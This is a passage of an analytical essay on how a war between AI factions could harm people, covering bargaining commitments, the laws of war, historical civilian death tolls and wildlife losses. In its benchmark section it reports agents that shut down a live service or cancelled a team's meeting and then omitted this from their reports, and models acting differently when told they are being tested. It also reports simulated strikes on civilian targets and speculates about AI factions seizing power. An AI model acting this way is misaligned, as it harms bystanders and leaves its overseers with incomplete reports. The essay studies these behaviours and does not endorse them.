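But with a simulated war to fall back on, the aligned system would have little reason to accept a deal that gave it only 25. It would be tempted to stand firm, and its opponent would lose the leverage that hostages had provided. The opponent might foresee this and refuse to sign. To solve this, DiGiovanni proposes that each side commit to the same demands it would have made if the other had not signed. The aligned system would then give up as much as before, so the threat would be just as profitable. The agreement would matter only if the bargaining failed, in which case people would be safer.

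The parties might also disagree about which fallback to use, which would recreate the original problem. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied systems that can read each other's code. They found conditions under which self-interest would lead each system to choose a fallback that leaves it no worse off than if it had conceded everything the other side demanded. These conditions are demanding, since each system must be able to check how the other would have responded to different commitments, and must not expect that systems that reject the agreement will bargain harder as a result. The proof also assumes that both systems commit at the same time.

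DiGiovanni thinks advanced AI systems will probably use such agreements without being told to, but that early mistakes could rule them out. For instance, developers might forbid a system to change its goals without human approval, a sensible precaution against misalignment. If a war then killed the humans who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal, so DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case.

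These agreements protect whatever their parties value. A fallback that rules out doomsday devices still allows both sides to fight for power in places where people live. If one side cares about those people, it can ask for a fallback that spares them too. If neither does, they have no reason to take people hostage, but also no reason to ask for their safety.

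## Whether AI factions would spare noncombatants

Most armies accept, at least officially, the norm of noncombatant immunity, which forbids attacking people who take no part in the fighting. This norm could protect people even if no faction bargained for their safety, but only if AI factions had some reason to follow it.

### What the norm requires

The fullest legal version is *Protocol 1 Additional to the Geneva Conventions* (1977), a treaty that most countries have joined and the United States has not. Lawyers usually divide its protection of civilians into three parts:

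- Distinction (articles 48, 51 and 52) means attacking only fighters and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage.
- Proportionality (article 51) rules out an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete military advantage.
- Precautions (article 57) include checking the target, choosing a less destructive weapon and giving a warning where possible. If two targets offer a similar advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians less.

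An indifferent faction would probably break the last of these rules most often. If it blacked out a city because that was slightly easier than destroying its rival's own substation, it would violate article 57 without wanting to hurt anybody.

The ethical ideas behind these rules are much older. Under the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, a person may do something with a foreseen bad effect if the act is permissible in itself, the bad effect is neither the aim nor the means to it, and the good outweighs the bad. A pilot may therefore bomb an arms factory knowing that some people living nearby will die, but may not bomb those people to frighten the factory's workers.

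The philosopher Michael Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), thought this too lenient, since the pilot can avoid wanting the deaths without doing anything differently. He argued that attackers must also try to reduce the harm and accept some risk to themselves in doing so. One of his examples is a British soldier in the First World War who threw bombs into cellars where Germans might be hiding. He shouted a warning first in case French families were down there, although this gave any Germans a chance to shoot.

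An indifferent AI faction usually passes the older test of intention because it doesn't want anyone dead, but it fails Walzer's test because it won't give up anything to avoid killing people.

### People as neutrals

Most civilians in human wars belong to one of the warring sides. In a war between AI factions, people may belong to none of the factions, which would make them more like citizens of a neutral country.

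Legally, neutrals have stronger protection than enemy civilians. The Hague Conventions of 1907 forbid armies to enter neutral territory at all, so an attacker can't justify harm there by weighing it against a military gain. But a neutral country must also keep armies from using its territory. Some governments hold that if it can't or won't, the opposing side may attack those armies there. People probably couldn't remove hidden copies of an AI faction's software from their cities, so they might lose the protection of neutrality.

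In practice, the safety of neutrals has depended heavily on what they could do to anyone who harmed them. On 1 April 1944 American bombers mistook the Swiss town of Schaffhausen for a German target and killed 40 people. The United States apologized and paid compensation to a government whose goodwill it wanted. In February 1917 Germany began letting its submarines sink neutral merchant ships on sight, and two months later the United States entered the war against it. German leaders had foreseen this and gambled on winning first.

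People could deter AI factions in the same way only while they still had power stations, factories or armies that could change which faction won.

### Why human armies comply

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (Morrow, 2007) explains compliance mainly by reciprocity, in which each side follows the laws so that the other will too. A treaty helps because it lets each side know what to expect. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, The New Rambler's review of Morrow's later book, a country's choice to ratify also shows which limits it is likely to accept.

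In *Order within anarchy*, Morrow compared how opposing sides treated prisoners and civilians, used chemical weapons, and behaved in other areas during twentieth-century wars between states. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied better, but ratification made no difference to how other governments behaved. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified. Compliance on the treatment of civilians was among the worst. Violations also tend to come early in a war, which is a bad sign for wars between AI factions because they might be over in days.

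In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco are more pessimistic about treaties. They analyzed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that countries that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions deliberately killed fewer civilians, even when the signatories were democracies or both sides had signed. The killing depended more on strategy, because armies attacked civilians when they expected this to force an early surrender or reduce the enemy's war production. Neither the type of government nor ethnic and religious differences explained it.

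The political scientist Alexander Downes, in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), studied wars between states since 1816 and found two main reasons governments target civilians. One is desperation, when a long war with mounting losses leads a government to starve or bomb the enemy's population in the hope of avoiding defeat or saving its own soldiers. The other is a plan to annex land whose inhabitants might resist. Democracies were no less likely than other governments to attack civilians, and in long wars of attrition they were somewhat more likely to do so.

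These findings differ partly because the studies covered different conduct. Morrow graded conduct on several subjects, and reciprocity should work best where the injured side can retaliate quickly and in kind, as when both sides hold prisoners. Valentino and colleagues looked only at the deliberate killing of civilians, where reciprocity seems to be weak. It is also hard to separate the effect of signing a treaty from the character of the countries that sign. Expected gains probably explain attacks on civilians better than the law does.

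### Which reasons apply to AI factions

The modern law of war is meant to work without reciprocity. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) describes an older approach, in which the rules bound a country only against enemies that had also accepted them, and the country could stop complying if those enemies broke the rules. Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law* recounts how governments removed the explicit forms of reciprocity after the Second World War. But the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that humane conduct still depends on reciprocity in practice.

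If armies spare enemy civilians mainly to protect their own from retaliation, AI factions lack the most important reason to do so. Suppose an army would gain 3 units from an attack that kills enemy civilians, but would lose 1 unit in every later round of the war because the enemy would retaliate against its civilians. If the war has a 75% chance of continuing after each round, the army can expect an average of three more rounds, so the gain and the loss are equal. If the war is likely to last longer, the army does better by holding back. An AI faction that is indifferent to humans has no civilians of its own, so it loses nothing from this kind of retaliation, however long the war lasts.

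Reciprocity also depends on the two sides expecting to deal with each other again. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four language models played 320 games in which they could go to war. War broke out in 65% of the ordinary games and 42.5% of those in which the players could communicate. Every game with a known length of ten rounds ended in war. A conflict that permanently decides who holds power is similar, because the loser will never be able to retaliate.

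Concern for reputation might protect noncombatants better, at least before a takeover. A government could refuse electricity to a faction known to have poisoned a river. But it would have to know who was responsible, and in July 2026 even OpenAI didn't realize at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. After a takeover, the only observers that mattered would be other AI systems. One that was indifferent to humans wouldn't object to the deaths themselves, but if it feared becoming too weak to fight back, it might take them as a sign of how the killer would treat it.

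Military efficiency would prevent some attacks and encourage others. Most deliberate massacres would waste ammunition against a rival that neither cares about people nor needs their work. Precautions cost time and resources too, however, and efficiency alone gives a faction no reason to pay for them. Such a faction might follow the rule of distinction almost perfectly while ignoring proportionality. Downes's second cause could also apply, since a faction that seized land for factories might want to remove inhabitants who could sabotage them. (People who are still useful have some protection for that reason, but their work also makes them worth killing to a rival.)

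Outsiders can usually enforce the laws of war only against an offender that has lost. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) describes how a military commission convicted Colonel Sato and 24 other Japanese officers in December 1948 of murdering American prisoners. The officers had acted under a law that made air raids on Japan a crime. The trial was possible because the United States had defeated and occupied Japan. Nobody could try the winner of a war between AI factions, although a government might seize a faction's machines before a takeover.

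It is unclear whether the laws of war would apply to AI factions. Drinkall (2025) notes in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* that these laws bind only human beings, so strictly speaking an AI system can neither obey nor break them.

### How language models treat civilians in tests

AI factions might spare people because of values they had learned. Language models learn from human writing, which mostly condemns killing civilians, though it often excuses particular cases. Developers then train the models further to avoid harm.

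Models nearly always refuse to help with obvious war crimes. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) wrote 322 requests that violated rules on the Red Cross's list of 161 customary rules of war, including one for the best ways to terrorize a population into submission. Eight models refused between 89% and 100% of them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls these refusals encouraging but fragile, because the requests were blunt and real misuse would be better disguised. Models also know the rules fairly well. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), they correctly answered between 81% and 95% of questions about military law and ethics.

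They do worse when they have to plan an operation. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from wars since 1945, with the names removed. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92% of the decisions where it applied and GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5%, but three models small enough to run on a laptop complied in only 31% to 39%. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations, attacks on protected sites for 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians for 19%. Compressing one of the small models to use less memory reduced its compliance from 31% to 7.5%. Three of the nine models also judged the responses, using checklists from military lawyers, so their own scores may be too high.

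Li and colleagues think the models failed mainly because they didn't notice which rules applied. If so, more capable models should keep improving. This is less reassuring if a faction is indifferent to noncombatants, because it would notice a hospital and might attack it anyway.

Drinkall tested how models choose targets over the course of a conflict. In each simulation, six copies of one model each ran an invented country for 14 turns and chose up to three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes on military, dual-use or purely civilian targets. Each model went through the simulation 30 times.

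| Model | Games with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian targets struck per game | Dual-use objects struck per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two thirds | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About one third | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one sixth | 0.9 | 14.8 |

The average expected death toll of the models' strikes on civilian or dual-use targets also rose during the games, from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. All three models are now old, the long list of strikes may have encouraged aggression, and no humans played for comparison.

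The last column of the table matters most for collateral harm. The models differed widely in how often they attacked places like hospitals and refugee camps, but hardly at all in how often they attacked power stations, ports and bridges. Attacks on this kind of infrastructure can be lawful. Drinkall counted a strike on a power station as only ten deaths, based on casualties in similar historical attacks. That omits later deaths from lost services, which probably outnumbered direct deaths in Iraq.

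Desperation may weaken models' restraint, much as Downes found with governments. In Payne's nuclear war games, GPT-5.2 never threatened civilians, even at its most aggressive, but Gemini 3 Flash, facing a deadline, threatened to launch its nuclear weapons at its opponent's "population centers." When Jensen and colleagues added sentences to some scenarios saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or use more often.

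Models may also behave better when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), models rated from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war, given facts such as its chance of success and whether it would kill many or few civilians. Their answers changed when the prompt began with an extra sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values. A model's concern for civilians in an obvious test is therefore weak evidence of how it would act in a real conflict.

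Ordinary office work may better show whether AI agents are indifferent to bystanders, because nothing about it suggests a test of ethics. *ClashBench* (2026) gives agents tasks that they can complete only by taking something from another user. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to start a training job on a chip that was already running a live service. It shut down the service, started the job and reported only that training was under way. In another, Qwen3.8-Max canceled a team's regular meeting to get a room for clients and didn't mention the cancellation. The stakes were low, and these are single cases. Still, neither agent had any reason to be hostile to the people it harmed, who were using something it needed.

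Armed forces already rely on such models. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) report in *Testing the Limits* that language models helped to identify and rank targets in the American war against Iran, in which US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. They add that AI companies' safety tests don't cover the law of war. For now, people approve the strikes, but systems trained to produce targets quickly could later be part of a faction that strikes without human approval.

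### The case for restraint

A faction might spare people without caring about them. One reason is that it may need human goodwill. If two factions want the same government's data centers, the one that has just cut power to that government's capital is at a disadvantage. Restraint can also make a war easier to end. The peace research institute PRIO argues that restraint leaves fewer grievances, and a faction that hoped to run a country after the war would face fewer saboteurs.

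An aligned faction could also demand that its rival spare people, as a condition of peace or as a rule for the war. Suppose the factions are fighting over a prize worth 100 units, the rival would lose 1 unit by taking precautions, and the aligned faction would give up 20 to protect people. Any transfer to the rival of between 1 and 20 units leaves both better off, so they have good reason to agree. The rival might then treat people as hostages, threatening to kill them just to get a larger transfer. For the agreement to hold, the rival must also expect the transfers to stop if it cheats, but it may be unclear who carried out a cyber attack.

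Better technology should make precautions easier. An AI system could work out which pumps and hospitals depend on a power line before cutting it, a job that might take human planners weeks. Shoker and Dorsey point out that the law can require more of attackers when technology makes further precautions feasible, but they doubt this will happen in practice. The Pentagon says that new tools cut the time to check information about civilians by 97% in one exercise, but the time saved may only speed up strikes. During 2025 the staff of the Pentagon's center for protecting civilians fell from about 40 to nine.

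These reasons deserve less weight in a close race, where a faction can give up a large advantage by sparing noncombatants, than under a lone ruler, which would give up very little. Human governments have most of the same reasons, as well as citizens of their own to protect, yet *War Unbound* (Hathaway, 2024) describes the wars in Gaza and Ukraine as a breakdown of international law. AI factions would probably show the most restraint early on, while people still controlled things the factions needed.

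### The technicians in a rival's data center

Suppose 60 people keep an AI faction's largest data center running. They replace failed parts, repair the cooling system and refuel the generators, and most of them believe they work for an ordinary cloud computing company. A rival faction wants to disable the data center.

Under Article 51, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Red Cross guidance from 2009 sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause military harm, or death or destruction among protected people and objects. It must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend it to help one side against the other. Making artillery shells fails the second condition, and replacing a server part probably does too. An engineer who fights off the rival's cyber attack while it is happening may well meet all three.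 *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) deals with the second condition when civilians use AI in cyber operations, which puts software between a person's act and the harm.

The rival could therefore lawfully destroy the building if the military gain were large enough, but it would have to count the technicians as civilians and warn them if it could. A ten-minute warning would give people time to leave but not to move the servers, so it would do little to hinder an attack meant to destroy hardware. If the attack were meant to destroy software that existed only there, the warning might ruin it, because the defender could start copying the files elsewhere.

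Walzer's treatment of war workers is harder to apply. He allows attacks on people at work making what soldiers need to fight, such as weapons, but not on people making what soldiers need to live, such as food. An AI faction needs the same servers to exist and to fight, so a technician who maintains them is like both a farmer and an arms maker. If that makes technicians fair targets, the same reasoning could extend to power station workers, chip makers and a large part of a modern economy, which is a strong reason to treat technicians like farmers.

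An indifferent faction would care more about how quickly its rival could replace technicians than about whether the law protected them. If an agency could send 60 new technicians within a week, killing the old ones would achieve little. But if only three engineers understood the cooling system, the faction might benefit from killing them at home, where the law protects them most clearly. Training more people or building robots to do this work would make the engineers safer, because killing them would achieve less.

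## Deaths of bystanders in human wars

No AI factions have fought a war, so the best evidence on how many bystanders a large war could kill comes from wars between people. Weapons kill some bystanders directly, and others die indirectly from the hunger, disease and lost services that a war brings. Indirect deaths are much harder to count.

### The world wars

The Second World War killed more people than any other war, and the First World War was also among the deadliest. The table gives the range of common estimates for both.

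| War | Military deaths | Civilian deaths | Share of the world's people |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 9–11 million | 6–13 million | About 1% |
| Second World War | 21–25 million | 38–55 million | About 3% |

Estimates of civilian deaths vary widely because several of the worst-hit states, including Russia, the Ottoman Empire and China, kept poor records or collapsed. Historians also disagree about which deaths to count. Most totals for the First World War leave out deaths from the influenza pandemic that began in 1918, which troop movements helped to spread and which may have killed 50 million people.

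These totals overstate collateral harm, because many of the civilians were targets. Germany murdered about six million Jews and deliberately starved Soviet cities. Roughly 20 million civilians died of hunger and disease in the Second World War, and it is often unclear whether anyone intended those deaths.

### How researchers estimate indirect deaths

A death certificate may record malaria as the cause of death, but it can't show whether the patient would have lived in peacetime. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, which are deaths beyond the number expected without the war.

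*The 2003 Iraq War and Avoidable Death Toll* compares the main methods of counting war deaths. The best method is to record deaths as they happen, but few countries manage this during a war. More often, researchers survey a sample of households and ask who has died. They can also compare censuses from before and after the war. If a province should have grown to 1.05 million people and the census counts 900,000, 150,000 are missing. Some of those people moved away, and others were never born because couples put off having children. Researchers must subtract both groups to estimate the deaths. Adding up news reports and eyewitness accounts is the least reliable method.

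A survey also needs a baseline, the death rate the country would have had in peacetime. The best-known surveys are the five that the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organization, ran in the Democratic Republic of Congo, where several African armies fought from 1998 to 2002. According to the Humanitarian Practice Network's *Mortality surveys in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, a newspaper put the whole country's toll at 100,000 when the IRC had already estimated 12,000 excess deaths in a single health district.

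The last of the surveys, by Coghlan, Ngoy and colleagues, in *Mortality in the Democratic Republic of Congo*, covered 14,000 households and the 16 months from January 2006. It found 2.2 deaths per 1,000 people per month. The baseline was 1.4, the average for sub-Saharan Africa, and the population was about 59.9 million. The excess is then

(2.2 − 1.4) / 1,000 × 59.9 million × 16 ≈ 767,000

Coghlan and colleagues worked region by region and got 727,000. The choice of baseline matters far more than that difference.

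| Baseline (deaths per 1,000 per month) | Where it comes from | Excess deaths in 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | UNICEF's estimate for Congo before the war | 958,000 |
| 1.4 | Average for sub-Saharan Africa | 767,000 |
| 2.0 | Critics of the surveys | 192,000 |

### The dispute over 5.4 million deaths in Congo

The IRC estimated from the five surveys that there were 5.4 million excess deaths between August 1998 and April 2007, 2.1 million of them after the war formally ended. Violence caused only 0.4% of the deaths in the last survey. Most deaths were from malaria, diarrhea and other diseases that clinics can treat, and nearly half of the dead were children under five.

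The Human Security Report Project, a Canadian research group, thought this total was much too high. According to African Arguments' *Human Security Report* (2010), the group objected that the first two surveys hadn't sampled representative places, and that Congo, one of the poorest countries in Africa, would have had an unusually high death rate even in peacetime. With a higher baseline death rate, the toll from the last three surveys fell from more than 2.8 million to less than 900,000.

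Congo Research Group's *How many people really died in Congo* (2010) sides with the IRC on the baseline. Congo's 1984 census implied a rate of 1.3, and the IRC had used 1.5 in its earlier surveys to avoid exaggerating. But there had been no census since, and the old figures may have missed many deaths. The surveys may have missed deaths too. In the last survey, more than a fifth of the households visited were empty or had no adult at home, and a limited check in 2002 had found mortality 43% higher in empty households.

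The objection to the first two surveys seems stronger. They covered only the east of the country and account for roughly 2.6 million of the 5.4 million deaths. The true total may well be less than half of the IRC's figure, though even one million deaths would make the war one of the worst since 1945.

Andrew Mack, who directed the Human Security Report Project, also reports in *Ensuring Health Statistics in Conflict are Evidence-Based* (2010) that countries experienced a combined 480 years of major war between 1970 and 2008, and that national child mortality rose in only 5% of those years. Wars could do harm without raising the national rate, because vaccines and better health care were lowering child mortality almost everywhere, and most wars were too small or too local to reverse the trend. Mortality can still rise steeply inside the war zone. *Mortality among populations affected by armed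 conflict in northeast Nigeria* estimates that three Nigerian states lost 4% to 5% of their people between 2016 and 2019 because of the crisis there.

### How many people die indirectly for each direct death

The most widely used figure is four indirect deaths for each direct one. It comes from a 2008 report for the Geneva Declaration, an agreement among governments to reduce armed violence. The report's chapter *The Many Victims of War*, by Small Arms Survey, compares 13 conflicts and finds that most had between 3 and 15 indirect deaths per direct death. It proposes four as a reasonable, conservative average.

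The ratio of indirect to direct deaths was nearly 16 in Sierra Leone and about two in Darfur, while Kosovo had almost no indirect deaths. Small Arms Survey attributes the differences mainly to how healthy people were before the war, how quickly aid arrived, and how long and intense the fighting was. Kosovo's war was short, its people had decent health care, and aid reached the refugees quickly. Some of the other ratios are doubtful. The ratio for Congo is based on the IRC's surveys, and the one for Iraq in 1991 on Daponte's disputed estimate.

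*How Death Outlives War*, from the Costs of War project at Brown University, estimates 3.6 to 3.8 million indirect deaths in the places where the United States fought after the attacks of September 2001, and at least 4.5 million deaths in all. The estimate is little help in checking the Geneva ratio, because the project applied that ratio to its own count of direct deaths, which Common Dreams' *Deaths in Post-9/11 War Zones Top 4.5 Million* gives as 906,000 to 937,000. The project says that nobody can quantify the full toll.

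A survey in Gaza found far more direct than indirect deaths, nearly the reverse of the Geneva ratio. For *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 2,000 households about the 15 months up to early January 2025. They estimated 75,200 violent deaths and 8,540 excess deaths from other causes, or about nine direct deaths for each indirect one. An earlier projection had assumed four indirect deaths for each direct death. Conditions later got much worse, with famine in Gaza City by August 2025, so the indirect share has probably risen.

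Even a careful survey may not measure indirect deaths precisely. A study of the Iraq war that began in 2003 estimated 405,000 excess deaths and attributed about 60% of them to violence, which leaves roughly 160,000 indirect deaths. The study gave no range for the indirect deaths, but *Estimating Indirect War Deaths Directly* (Spagat and van Weezel, 2018) reports one of −210,000 to +410,000. The data therefore can't rule out that the non-violent death rate fell during the war, although Spagat and van Weezel think it probably rose.

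A fixed ratio is therefore a poor way to forecast the harm from a war between AI factions, and the differences between wars are a better guide. Indirect deaths should be most common if the factions destroy essential services and keep aid from arriving, and least common if the war is brief and other countries can help.

### Peoples caught between outside powers

People may belong to none of the AI factions, so the closest precedent is a war that outside powers fight on someone else's land. The table gives rough estimates of bystander deaths in six such wars, including some deliberate killings.

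| Place | Period | Deaths | Share of local population |
|---|---|---|---|
| German East Africa | 1914–18 and the famine after | About 300,000 civilians | About 4% |
| Iran | 1917–19 | Perhaps 1–2 million | About 10–20% |
| Nauru | 1942–45 | About 500 | About a quarter |
| Northern Vietnam | 1944–45 | 400,000–2 million | About 3–15% |
| Manila | February–March 1945 | About 100,000 | About 10% |
| Laos | 1964–73 | 20,000–200,000, including fighters | About 1–7% |

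**East Africa.** Britain and Germany fought over each other's colonies in East Africa during the First World War, and both relied on African porters. Pack animals were hard to use on the narrow paths, which turned to mud in the rains (1914-1918-online). Britain used more than a million porters and other followers. About one in ten died, mostly of disease and exhaustion, and porters' deaths outnumbered those of Britain's African soldiers by roughly ten to one. Some historians estimate that 300,000 or more porters died, but their figures include people who left the service alive. *Deaths and Statistics* (Hay and Burke, 2026) is the latest reassessment of the toll.

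The porters were hardly willing parties to the war, since all sides conscripted them (Murphy 2015, *Carrier Corps*). The British paid theirs, but Murphy still calls the corps "little more than a press gang." In March 1917 British commanders demanded another 160,000 men and got almost 120,000 (Hodges, *African Manpower Statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-1918*). The British had a reason to keep porters alive, and they improved rations and medical care as the war went on.

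The armies had less reason to protect the villages the porters came from. They took grain and cattle, and the men away working as porters couldn't plant the next crop. In Ugogo, in what is now central Tanzania, drought followed, and famine killed about 30,000 of 150,000 people. Estimates for the whole colony are much less certain, partly because historians have published little on wartime food there, as 1914-1918-online's *Food and Nutrition (Africa)* notes.

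Iran declared itself neutral in 1914, but Ottoman, Russian and British troops fought on its territory. They bought or seized grain and the animals that carried it. Drought ruined harvests, landowners hoarded what was left, and typhus, cholera and influenza spread among hungry people. The historian Mohammad Gholi Majd estimates that 8 to 10 million people died, but he starts from a population figure that most specialists consider far too large. British officers fed some starving people by employing them to build roads that the army could use. Britain cared about Iran mainly as a route and a source of supplies, so its relief went mostly to places where its troops were.

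Japan occupied the Pacific island of Nauru in 1942 and deported 1,200 of its roughly 1,800 people to the distant atoll of Truk, both to work there and to leave fewer people to feed on Nauru. American attacks cut off Truk's supplies, and more than 450 of the deported Nauruans died there, mostly of hunger and disease.

Concern for bystanders can weaken during a battle, as it did in Manila. The Philippines was an American territory, and General Douglas MacArthur refused to let aircraft bomb the city because of the people in it. As American losses rose, commanders relaxed their limits on artillery, which then killed large numbers of civilians. Japanese troops murdered tens of thousands more, a large part of the total toll.

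**Vietnam.** The Vietnamese famine is probably the best example of outside powers causing mass deaths that none of them intended. Japan occupied the country but left French officials in charge until March 1945. Both the Japanese and the French took rice from northern farmers and made them plant jute and other industrial crops on some of their land. The north normally imported rice from the south, but American bombers attacked the railways and ships that carried it. When storms damaged the autumn harvest of 1944, the war turned the shortfall into a famine, as it had in Bengal. Southern Vietnam still had rice to spare, and power stations in Saigon burned some of it as fuel because coal could no longer arrive from the north.

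**Laos.** In 1962 the great powers agreed that Laos would be neutral. North Vietnam kept using it as a supply route, and the United States dropped more than two million tons of bombs there from 1964 to 1973. The United States had Laotian allies and let its ambassador veto targets, which helped protect the main towns but did much less for villages near the supply route. Nobody counted the dead reliably. Many small bombs failed to explode, and they have killed or injured about 20,000 people since the war ended.

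### Where the comparison breaks down

Human armies needed people in a way that AI factions might not. Britain had a reason to feed its porters because it needed their labor, but it also sent them to war for that reason. A faction with its own trucks would have left them at home. People who are no longer useful to the warring factions could therefore be spared forced labor but exposed to neglect.

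Armies also compete with civilians for food, as they did for grain in Iran and Vietnam. Servers do not need food, so famine should be less likely if an AI faction fights with electricity from its own power plants. Famine could still follow if the faction takes the fuel, trucks and fertilizer that farmers need, or if it burns food to generate electricity, as power stations in Saigon did.

Human armies risked catching the diseases they spread. That risk would not restrain machines, and the same is true of biological weapons. Human wars also end partly because people can't bear any more. Russia left the First World War after its soldiers deserted and its cities ran short of bread, and hunger and mutiny helped end Germany's war a year later. Machines don't get tired or miss their families, but a faction could still run out of chips, energy or any chance of winning, and the war might end within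 days anyway. A quick war would probably cause fewer indirect deaths, provided somebody could repair the damage afterwards.

There are also reasons to expect less harm than in the past. Even in the Soviet Union, which lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, more than 85% of the population survived. Weapons have become more accurate since then. Hundreds of American attack flights failed to bring down the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam during the 1960s, but a few laser-guided bombs did it in 1972. Mack reports that the average conflict caused about 10,000 battle deaths a year in the 1950s and only about 1,000 in the 2000s.

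Accuracy can't explain all of that decline, since Mack also credits changes in the kinds of wars countries fight. His figures also end before the wars in Syria, Ethiopia's Tigray region and Ukraine. Accurate weapons protect bystanders only if the attacker chooses targets away from them. Israel has one of the world's most advanced air forces, but Spagat and colleagues estimate that violence killed 3.4% of Gaza's people in 15 months.

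### The range of outcomes

When outside powers have fought over a people's land, the worst documented disasters have killed about 1% to 25% of the local population. That range overstates the usual death toll, because historians study famines and massacres more than places where armies passed through and did little harm. Many neutral countries lost hardly anyone. At the other extreme, the German lands probably lost 15% to 35% of their people in the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648), when Swedish, French, Spanish and other armies fought across them.

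Losses on that scale have always been local, so people could flee to somewhere quieter and food could eventually come from outside. A war between AI factions that killed the same share of people as the Second World War, about 3%, would kill about 250 million today. Killing a quarter of humanity, about two billion people, would require a war that did as much damage everywhere as the worst wars did in one place.

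The historical record doesn't rule this out. In 2018 the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analyzed 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that among the larger wars, the number falls slowly with size. Of the wars that kill more than 100,000 soldiers, about three in ten kill more than a million, so the largest war so far is a poor guide to the largest possible one. The record also contains no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, and it could never contain a war that killed everyone, because no one would survive to record it. The Rutgers team estimates that famine after a large nuclear war would kill more than five billion people, at least 60 times the toll of the Second World War.

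## Wildlife in war zones as a model of indifferent harm

Wild animals may be a better model than civilians for people caught between AI factions, because animals belong to no side in a human war. Soldiers rarely see them as enemies, can't negotiate with them, and seldom count how many die.

Indifferent harm is harm that someone causes while giving no weight to the victim's survival. It is broader than collateral harm because it also includes a soldier shooting an antelope for dinner. He shoots the antelope deliberately, but he only wants the meat, and canned beef would satisfy him equally well.

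Fighters sometimes use animals to bargain with people who care about them. *War and wildlife* (Gaynor, Fiorella and colleagues, 2016) describes how Congolese rebels threatened in 2007 to kill gorillas in Virunga National Park if officials retaliated against the rebels. Another rebel group promised to protect the rare northern white rhino, apparently to win sympathy abroad.

### War in African reserves

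In 2018 the ecologists Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle published one of only two large-scale studies of how war affects wildlife. They got the idea in Gorongosa, a national park in Mozambique that had lost most of its animals in a civil war. According to Princeton University (2018), they wondered whether the same had happened across Africa.

The study, which Daskin and Pringle (2022) summarize in *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*, covered 36 species of large plant-eating mammals in 126 reserves in 19 countries from 1946 to 2010. They calculated 253 yearly growth factors from repeated counts. A population with a factor of 1 is stable, and one with a factor of 0.95 halves in about 14 years. They compared these factors with the number of years in which armed conflict had reached each reserve.

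In peacetime, populations were stable on average. One year of conflict every two to five decades was enough to push the average growth factor below 1, and in the reserves with the most frequent conflict almost every population shrank. Conflict frequency predicted population trends better than any other variable tested, including drought, mining, reserve size and quality of government.

The number of people killed in the fighting made no significant difference to wildlife. That suggests weapons were not the main danger to animals, since a war with few human deaths could be as bad for them as a much bloodier one.

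Few populations disappeared completely, so most still had a chance to recover. An exception was the northern white rhino, whose last wild population, in Garamba National Park in the Democratic Republic of Congo, died out after the wars there. The only two survivors are females in captivity in Kenya.

The finding that complete loss was rare may be too optimistic, because researchers avoid war zones. Daskin and Pringle note that just five countries supply 81% of the records on large African mammals in a leading wildlife database. A population that hunters wiped out before anyone counted it can't appear in a study like this. Daskin and Pringle also expect animals outside reserves to have fared worse, but they have little data to check this.

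### The collapse and recovery of Gorongosa

Mozambique's civil war lasted from 1977 to 1992, and much of the fighting took place in and around Gorongosa National Park. Militias based there hunted large mammals, mainly for meat, and ivory helped pay for the war.

*War-induced collapse and asymmetric recovery of large-mammal populations in Gorongosa National Park* (Stalmans, Massad and colleagues, 2019) compared aerial counts from before and after the war. Before the war, the nine large species tracked had a combined weight of about 9,300 kilograms per square kilometer, slightly more than in the Serengeti. By the mid-1990s this had fallen by 96%. By 2018 it had recovered to about 95% of its prewar level, but the mix of species was very different.

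| Animal | Before the war | In the 1990s | Since restoration began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffalo | About 6,000 | Down more than 99% | 1,958 in 2024 |
| Waterbuck (a large antelope) | About 3,000 | Down at least 90% | More than 55,000 in 2018 |
| Zebra | About 2,000 | Down at least 93% | 44 in 2018 |
| Lion | About 200 | A handful | In 2016, less than 30% of what the prey could support |

The prewar numbers of grazing animals come from *Anthropogenically driven spatial niche partitioning in a large herbivore assemblage*, and the first two lion figures from *The Primates of Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique*. The surveys covered different areas, so the comparison is rough. The first two postwar counts covered only about 3% and 5% of the park and missed small surviving herds.

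Waterbuck made up about 4% of the nine species' combined weight before the war and 74% in 2018. Stalmans and colleagues can't fully explain this increase. More waterbuck may have survived because they can live all year on floodplains that people can't easily reach and that have few trees to hold a snare.

The total has continued to rise. Stalmans and Peel (2020), in *Aerial wildlife count of the Gorongosa National Park, Mozambique, November 2020*, reported 90,000 animals in 60% of the park, and Club of Mozambique reports a record 110,513 large animals in October 2024.

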